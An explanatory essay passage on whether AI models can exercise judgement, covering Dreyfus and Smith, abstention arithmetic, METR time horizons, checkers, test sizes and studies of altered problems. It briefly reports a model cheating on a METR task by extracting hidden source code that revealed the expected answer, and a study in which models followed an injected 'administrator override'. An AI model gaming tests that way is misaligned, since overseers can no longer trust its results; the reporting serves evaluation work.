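Nobody in this debate thinks that reciting the facts is enough for good judgement, since the weak chess player can do that. Stored knowledge and judgement therefore differ for practical purposes, even if Stanley and Williamson are right. Their theory would make judgement a further kind of knowledge and Ryle's would make it an ability, but neither theory rules out a machine that has it.

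### How experts see a situation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, studied how people acquire judgement. In an early report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, they argued that people rely less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they become skilled. They later used this model to criticise expert systems, programs that engineers built by asking experts for their rules. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who promoted these systems, found that experts often disowned the rules they seemed to be following. They would agree with a rule, then add that anyone who saw enough patients would learn that it wasn't true.

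In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus use a driver to illustrate the stages. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sound no written rule can fully describe. A competent driver notices so much that he has to choose a goal, such as arriving quickly, to decide what to ignore. A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels that he is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do. An expert senses the problem and responds immediately. In a paper on medicine, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that experienced doctors work this way and deliberate, when they have time, to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

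Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account explains how people can escape Kant's regress, because practice gradually replaces rules with direct responses to situations. But they also write that a person responding intuitively feels no doubt, since doubt comes only with detached evaluation. This is a weakness in a guide to high-stakes decisions, because a doctor who feels no doubt may not order the test that would reveal a mistake.

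They also believed that learners become proficient only if they are emotionally involved, so that success elates them and failure hurts. A machine that performed expertly without emotion would therefore count against their theory. They wrote in the late 1990s that computers had not reached master level in any field with experienced experts, but chess programs have since overtaken every human player. This suggests that expert results in chess, at least, do not require an expert's feelings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about medicine.

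### Whether the regress applies to a system that learns

Dreyfus and Dreyfus criticised expert systems, which stored explicit rules, and contrasted them with a rival approach that modelled the brain and relied on learning and statistics. Language models descend from that rival approach. When a trained network receives a new case, its connections produce an output directly, without looking up a rule about which rule to apply.

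Kant's regress applies only to a system that needs a further rule to apply each rule. A trained network doesn't need one, so the regress does not show that it cannot judge. The network does follow the rules of arithmetic at every step, but those rules govern how to multiply numbers, and following them requires no decision about whether a fall counts as a head injury.

An engineer could argue that judgement is simply a skill that people learn from cases, as models do. Much of the philosophy supports this. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom required experience, Kant thought that practice sharpened judgement, and the Dreyfuses described how good results strengthen the responses that led to them and bad results weaken them. Training a model with rewards works similarly, although as far as anyone knows, the model doesn't feel elation or remorse about the results.

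Escaping the regress does not guarantee good judgement. Any finite set of examples fits more than one way of handling the next case, so a model may learn the usual dose of a drug without learning which patients need less. What a model learns also depends on the cases it practises on. It gets no practice in selecting the important details if every case arrives with them already selected, or in declining to answer if its training never rewards "I don't know".

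The regress also arises when people try to control a trained model with written instructions. A hospital might instruct a model to refer all complicated cases to a doctor, but the model would have to decide which cases are complicated. A longer instruction could help with the cases its writers foresaw. For other cases, the hospital would depend on what the model had learned.

### A case in which knowing the facts is not enough

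Suppose the woman on warfarin is 84 and lives alone. She has been confused for two days, and her daughter, who suspects a urinary infection, contacts a clinic to ask for an antibiotic. The woman's record includes a fall four days ago, listed among old appointments and repeat prescriptions.

A doctor or a language model could know every medical fact the decision requires. Urinary infections can cause confusion in older people. Bleeding inside the skull can also cause it, sometimes days after a fall, and warfarin makes such bleeding more likely. Some common antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect. A brain scan can detect the bleeding.

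Whoever handles the request first has to recognize that the fall matters, even though the daughter asked about an infection and her explanation is plausible. They also have to notice what information is missing, such as whether the woman hit her head, the result of her last blood-clotting test and how clearly she normally thinks. The daughter may be able to answer some of these questions at once, but waiting days for the other answers could be dangerous.

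The woman's wishes complicate the decision. After a long hospital stay last year, she said that she never wanted to go back. She may have meant weeks of treatment rather than a single scan, and in her present state she may be unable to say. Medical facts can't settle this, so someone has to talk to her as far as possible and ask her daughter what her mother would want.

An unnecessary trip to hospital would mean a tiring and perhaps distressing evening for the woman, but an untreated bleed could kill her. Nobody can rule out a bleed from the daughter's description, so the clinic should send the woman for urgent assessment unless it is clear that she would refuse. If the daughter had seen her mother slide gently onto a carpet, and her mother now had a fever and pain on urinating, an infection would be more likely. If the woman were dying of another illness and had made a considered decision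 to stay at home, caring for her there might be right. The same medical knowledge would apply in all three versions.

The case involves five parts of judgement that researchers can test separately:

- Choosing what is relevant. Researchers can move the fall to a less prominent place in the record or add unimportant details, neither of which should change the advice.
- Weighing considerations against one another. They can make the woman's refusal of hospital more or less definite and see whether the advice shifts in the right direction.
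- Noticing gaps. They can remove a necessary fact and see whether the model asks for it or silently assumes an answer.
- Matching caution to the stakes. They can keep the chance of error about the same, change how much harm an error would do, and see whether the model becomes more careful.
- Abstaining. They can include cases that need a physical examination or a specialist and see whether the model passes those on and deals with the others itself.

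Each test needs contrasting cases, because a model that sent everyone to hospital would be right about a woman who needed to go but wrong about clinic patients who did not. Aristotle observed that false premises can lead to a true conclusion, and one correct answer likewise proves little about how a model reached it. Researchers learn more by checking whether the answer changes when relevant facts change and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. Experts must decide what the right answers are, and they may disagree, particularly about how much weight to give a patient's earlier wishes.

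### Smith on judgement and caring what is true

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who also worked in computer science, set a higher standard in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In a summary of its argument, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith calls the calculation that computers excel at "reckoning" and describes judgement as deliberate, dispassionate thought that suits its situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* explains that "dispassionate" means fair and open-minded, not indifferent, because a person with judgement cares about getting things right.

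Smith expected reckoning systems to change the world, but he thought no existing or proposed form of AI would lead to genuine intelligence. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, he did not think the obstacle was a shortage of computing power. On his view, a more capable model could calculate better without coming closer to judgement.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how people should use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. For example, a clinic deciding how to handle requests at night has to compare a model with its own doctors, who may be tired or unavailable, and perhaps neither the model nor the doctors always meet Smith's standard.

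Researchers can test for much of the behaviour that caring about the truth should produce, such as looking for evidence against one's own answer, correcting mistakes and sticking to the data when the user hopes for a different result. But they cannot tell from these tests whether the model cares. A system that cared about the woman's welfare and one that cared about nothing could ask the same questions, send her for the same scan and receive the same score. For Smith, only the first could be exercising judgement, because his definition of judgement includes commitment.

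Responsibility is a separate problem. A hospital can discipline a doctor who ignores a fall, and the doctor may feel remorse and act differently afterwards. Developers can retrain a model that makes the same mistake, but even if it then scores better, it would still be unclear who should answer to the woman and her daughter for the harm.

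## The mathematics of errors when stakes are high

The decision about the woman on warfarin depended on weighing the harm of an unnecessary hospital trip against the harm of an untreated bleed. Simple arithmetic can make such comparisons exact, and can be used to calculate how confident a model should be before it answers and how much testing would justify relying on it.

### When to answer and when to abstain

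Suppose that a right answer brings a gain *G*, a wrong answer brings a loss *L*, and abstaining brings neither. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average result of answering is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If wrong answers do no harm, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making.

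The same arithmetic applies to the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA. The older model gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is the better choice only if 2*G* is more than 49*L*, which means the loss from a wrong answer must be less than about 4% of the gain from a right one. The newer model gave 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones per hundred, so a user would do better to ask neither model once the loss is more than about 85% of the gain.

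A threshold helps only if the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, *G* is 1 and *L* is 19. Answering everything gives 90 − 10 × 19 = −100. If the model reports 90% confidence every time, it should abstain in all 100 cases, which gives zero. Now suppose it reports higher confidence in 80 cases, where it is right 98% of the time, than in the other 20, where it is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy is still 90%, but it can answer the 80 and abstain on the 20, for an expected total of 78.4 − 1.6 × 19 = 48.

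Abstaining usually has drawbacks, because a doctor has to take over and the patient has to wait. If these amount to a loss of *C*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*). With *G* at 1, *L* at 19 and *C* at 2, the threshold is 85% instead of 95%. If waiting does as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, and the model should give its best guess. People have to choose these values, and the woman, her daughter and the clinic might weigh a night in hospital very differently.

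### Higher accuracy with greater harm

Expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error. A model that is 90% accurate, with errors that each cause 1 unit of harm, has an expected loss of 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 per decision. Suppose a new version is 95% accurate but its average error causes 3 units of harm. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is 50% higher even though it makes half as many errors.

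Fixing the mild errors first can't by itself raise the total harm. If developers removed five trivial mistakes and left five serious ones, the average error would be more harmful, but the total harm would still fall a little. The total can rise only if the new version makes serious errors that the old one did not, or if people use it differently. Staff who see fewer mistakes may give the model more important decisions or stop checking its work.

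Rabanser and colleagues use the same multiplication to score how safely agents behave. They rate the severity of each broken rule as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiply the average severity by the share of tasks with a violation, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule at the lowest severity in 40% of tasks scores 0.90, the same as one that breaks a rule at the highest severity in 10% of tasks, although few companies would consider them equally safe. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. Researchers who test medical advice also weight errors by the harm they could do.

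Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) treat reliability and safety as separate properties in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often and its design keeps every failure harmless.

### How errors build up over many steps

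An agent that repairs software or processes an insurance claim takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37% (0.99^100). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
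|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step noticed and fixed nine of every ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and fixed none. It would then complete 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time.

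The table also assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) tested this with two openly available reasoning models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the long and short versions shared. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. If the same happens in real work, a success rate measured on short tasks will make long ones look easier than they are.

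### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents handle longer tasks. It times human experts on software tasks, runs each agent several times on every task, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself.

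Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay. If the 50% horizon is *T*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

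Setting the chance of success to 0.99 and solving for *t* gives a 99% horizon of *T* × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about *T*/69. The 80% horizon is about *T*/3, and the 99.9% horizon is about *T*/690.

METR's measurements show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the factor of three Ord predicted. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough to his prediction given the noise in the data. Later that year, GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of five and a half, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizons were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost fourteen.

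METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, Ord's model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours, 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about three and a half minutes. With the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon measured for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be less than three hours.

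Rising capability still helps under Ord's model, because every horizon grows at the same rate. The 50% horizon is about 69 times the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, agents would have needed roughly four years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. With a doubling every 3.6 months, they would need less than two years. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been alike.

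The main uncertainty is how an agent's failure rate changes over the course of a task. Ord has since concluded that it probably falls, but Ruiqi Zhao shows that METR's curves can't settle this. Suppose that half the tasks in a test give an agent a 10% chance of failing in each hour and the other half give it a 50% chance. After one hour, 70% of attempts are still going, and after two hours 53% are. The failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second because the harder tasks ended more attempts early, even though the rate never changed on any task.

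On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore dependably complete many tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and a user who could recognise those tasks could delegate them.

The shape of the curve matters most at the success rates that hospitals and courts would want. Ord's model extrapolates from GPT-5's 50% horizon to a 99% horizon of about two minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through both the 50% and the 80% figures, extrapolates to about 30 seconds. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the test. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its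 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Even the 50% figures for recent models are very uncertain, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had just corrected a statistical mistake, and METR (2026) calculated that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

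METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general index of capability, but a large gap would be unsurprising given how METR chooses its tasks.

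### What a checker changes

A low success rate matters much less when a checker can recognise a right answer. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 0.6% chance of failing 100 independent attempts in a row (0.95 to the power of 100). If a perfect checker discards every wrong attempt, the user receives a right answer 99.4% of the time.

The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* does a similar calculation for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. Over four attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 41% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone who can check the answers, but someone who has to act on all of them needs every attempt to succeed.

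Computer-checked mathematics is an extreme case of this. An author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their false starts used computing time but could not make the final proof wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes another AI-found proof, in quantum computing theory, that Lean has certified and human experts have gone through.

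A checker can also stop errors from building up. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and can retry a step once when the checker rejects it, both tries fail in only one of every 10,000 steps. An agent needs that error rate to have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps correctly.

These calculations assume the attempts are independent. If a model fails a particular problem every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of those METR tasks, more attempts won't help. The checker must also be very good at rejecting wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 5% of attempts and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only 84% of the answers that pass will be right. If the checker passes 10% of wrong ones, that share falls to 34%.

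Agents may also learn to get past a weak checker. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The automatic tests alone could not detect the cheating, so human reviewers had to look at what the model had done.

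Most high-stakes decisions have no checker like Lean. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not that a prison sentence is fair. Doctors see how a patient does on the treatment they chose, but not how the same patient would have done on another. Sometimes nobody can test a decision without carrying it out, as with an operation or the deletion of a database. A checker may also cover only part of a decision. A brain scan would show whether the woman on warfarin had a bleed, but someone would first have to decide to order it.

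Without a checker, developers also find it harder to reward good answers during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two results that fit this pattern. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff and human scorers decided what counted as good.

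### How much testing a low failure rate requires

A hospital that uses a model without a checker needs evidence that the model seldom fails. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a model handles *n* independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*.

An unreliable model can pass a test by luck. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total. A perfect score on a 1,000-question benchmark shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

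Some industries require much lower error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the target is met, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers can't wait that long, so they also analyse how each part could fail and what would happen next. Nobody can yet analyse the inside of a large language model that thoroughly, so evidence about its failure rate has to come mainly from tests and records of use.

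The 30,000 cases must resemble the mix of work the model will do, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the operational profile. Running 300 cases 100 times each would not count as 30,000 cases, because the repeats would not show how the model handles other patients. An expert also has to recognise every failure. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the earlier cases may no longer count.

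Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest reducing new testing by using what people already know about a model, such as its results on related tasks. Since experts may disagree about how much that knowledge should count, the method starts from a range of assumptions and gives a range of answers. It treats each case as a session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover agents whose mistakes carry over into later work.

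Even a low failure rate makes a failure likely over enough cases. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has only a 37% chance of handling the next 10,000 without a failure.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks are not designed to identify models that abstain when they should. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Under such marking, *L* is zero, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame this incentive for the guessing that persists after post-training.

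Their mathematical result is about pretraining, the earlier stage. A model's probabilities can be used to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, by accepting each statement whose probability is high enough. A model that rarely generated false statements would sort them well. But if nothing in the training text separates the true statements from the false ones, a model that matches the text can't sort them well, so it must generate some false ones.

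In the theorem, the rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate of sorting errors, minus two corrections. One is small when each question has many plausible wrong answers, and the other is small when the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

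The proof allows for language models that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be far less useful. The theorem also sets no minimum for the errors that remain after post-training or when a model can search for documents. The marking clearly rewards guessing, but the arithmetic does not measure how much of a real model's guessing this incentive causes.

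Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks award points, because a few new tests of hallucination could not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Each question would include a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%. This reverses the abstention rule by starting from the threshold and setting the penalty so that a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Testers can vary the threshold and see whether the model abstains more often as the penalty grows.

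Developers can also change the rewards used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a method in which models state a confidence with each answer. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model gave it with 90% confidence and 0.04 if it gave it with 20% confidence. Models trained this way improved in both accuracy and calibration.

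This reward encourages honest confidence, but not abstention. If a model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p* squared, which is never below zero, so guessing is still rewarded. Whoever uses the model has to decide how much confidence is enough, based on the consequences of the particular decision.

### Whether enough capability would solve the problem

A perfect model would avoid every difficulty described here, so someone who expects models to keep improving could argue that capability will eventually be enough. The measure of outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues use shows how close an imperfect model can come to avoiding them.

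The measure is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore score differently for consistency. A model that succeeds on 90% of its runs at every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth scores 1. If both had 99% accuracy, the scores would be 0.96 and 1. Although the difference disappears only at 100%, it is already small at 99%, so greater capability does eventually remove most inconsistency of this kind.

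Higher accuracy makes errors rarer, but it does not limit the damage in the same way. A model with 99.99% accuracy can be as confident in its one wrong answer in 10,000 as in the rest, and that error could be a command that deletes a database. Under the abstention rule, letting the model answer everything is worthwhile only if an average error does less than 9,999 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true for sorting hospital correspondence, so an imperfect model could be dependable enough for that task. If one mistake could kill a patient, the clinic would need even higher accuracy, a way to catch the error in time, or a person to make the decision.

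## Laboratory tests of understanding

Researchers can use laboratory tests to check whether a language model has an internal model of its subject or relies on familiar associations. Some change a task and see whether the answers change as they should. Others look inside the language model for a representation of its subject, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. Neither kind of experiment can show whether a model is conscious.

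### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Teachers can learn a lot from a short exam because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a short exam works for a language model only if its misunderstandings resemble human ones. If they don't, a model could pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades built to impress.

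"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology that they were first asked to define. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, write its own example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The models failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. They misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the error rate so that 100% means pure guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

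People can have this problem too, as Ryle's weak chess player does. Mancoridis and colleagues argue, giving examples, that people who understood these concepts would not make the models' mistakes. A stronger test would give the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. Some of the marking is also open to dispute, such as judgments about whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

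The researchers also tested whether models are consistent. Each model wrote an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so in 1.5%. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions they had got right, and then graded those answers. The grades conflicted with the expected result in 33% of cases for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. Training a model to reason therefore improved one kind of consistency without clearly improving the other. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

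### Altered arithmetic problems

In an older line of experiments, researchers change a problem in ways that should not affect how to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from a popular set of school arithmetic questions and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which generally scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One possible reason for the lower scores is that some of the original problems were in the models' training text.

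The researchers then added details that sounded relevant but were not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by as much as 65%, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem often did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

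The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. A drop can be real without being statistically significant, especially with only 100 original problems to compare. But the retest makes it hard to claim that language models in general cannot reason. It did not cover the effect of irrelevant details, so the kiwi result still stands for the models of 2024.

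More capable models handle irrelevant details better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled irrelevant or excess text well, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini did not. All four models did badly when added text contradicted the task, such as a purported administrator override. It is debatable whether that is a failure of reasoning, since users sometimes change their instructions and expect a model to follow the new ones.

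Golsefid also made some of the problems unanswerable. The models reliably detected missing essential information and citations of fabricated evidence, but when a problem rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer instead of flagging the premise. This is the more worrying of the two failures for high-stakes work, because a doctor given an impossible weight for a patient needs to question it before calculating a dose.

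Newer models have done well on altered problems, with one clear exception. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed problems from a hard American mathematics competition in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody could have predicted the Opus 4.6 result from the model's capability alone. Some of the changes reverse or encode the text, so they test decoding as well as mathematics, and all the models handled simple word substitutions fairly well. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports that frontier models lost accuracy on altered olympiad-level problems.

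### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the most disputed of these experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

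Models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and eventually reached almost zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they could have written more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a way that generalises.

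The length of the solution only partly explained the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves for five disks, but it failed an 11-move puzzle called River Crossing. Three actors and their three agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle during training.

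In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long list of moves. Models sometimes stopped partway through, with a note that the list was cut short to avoid a very long answer. Some River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a computer program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote programs that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

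The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper focuses on solvable ones. The objection about length is less convincing. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before a model would have run out of space. Lawsen calculated that a model had enough room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks. Cutting the answer short could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

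Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to avoid long answers, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves solve them. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

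### Whether a collapse means a failure of reasoning

A sudden collapse in accuracy can occur even if a model uses the right method throughout. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a network that selects which earlier text to use. The output goes wrong when the accumulated error passes a threshold. In a simple version of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

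1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>,

where *r* measures how much noise each step adds. If *r* is 1/10,000, accuracy is about 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a collapse, but the only thing that has changed is the length.

They tested the formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. One task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi with an explicit rule. To find which disk to move at step *n*, the model had to write *n* in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Step 4 is 100 in binary, so the third disk moves. The models didn't have to devise a strategy, but their accuracy still collapsed as the formula predicted. Ord's model of long tasks, which assumes a constant chance of error at every step, fitted the results poorly.

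A good fit does not prove that this is the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli think that the model was switching between methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula worked once they required the model to use a single method. But their results show that a collapse in accuracy does not establish that a model has stopped reasoning, since a person who understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly might also make a slip somewhere in 255 moves.

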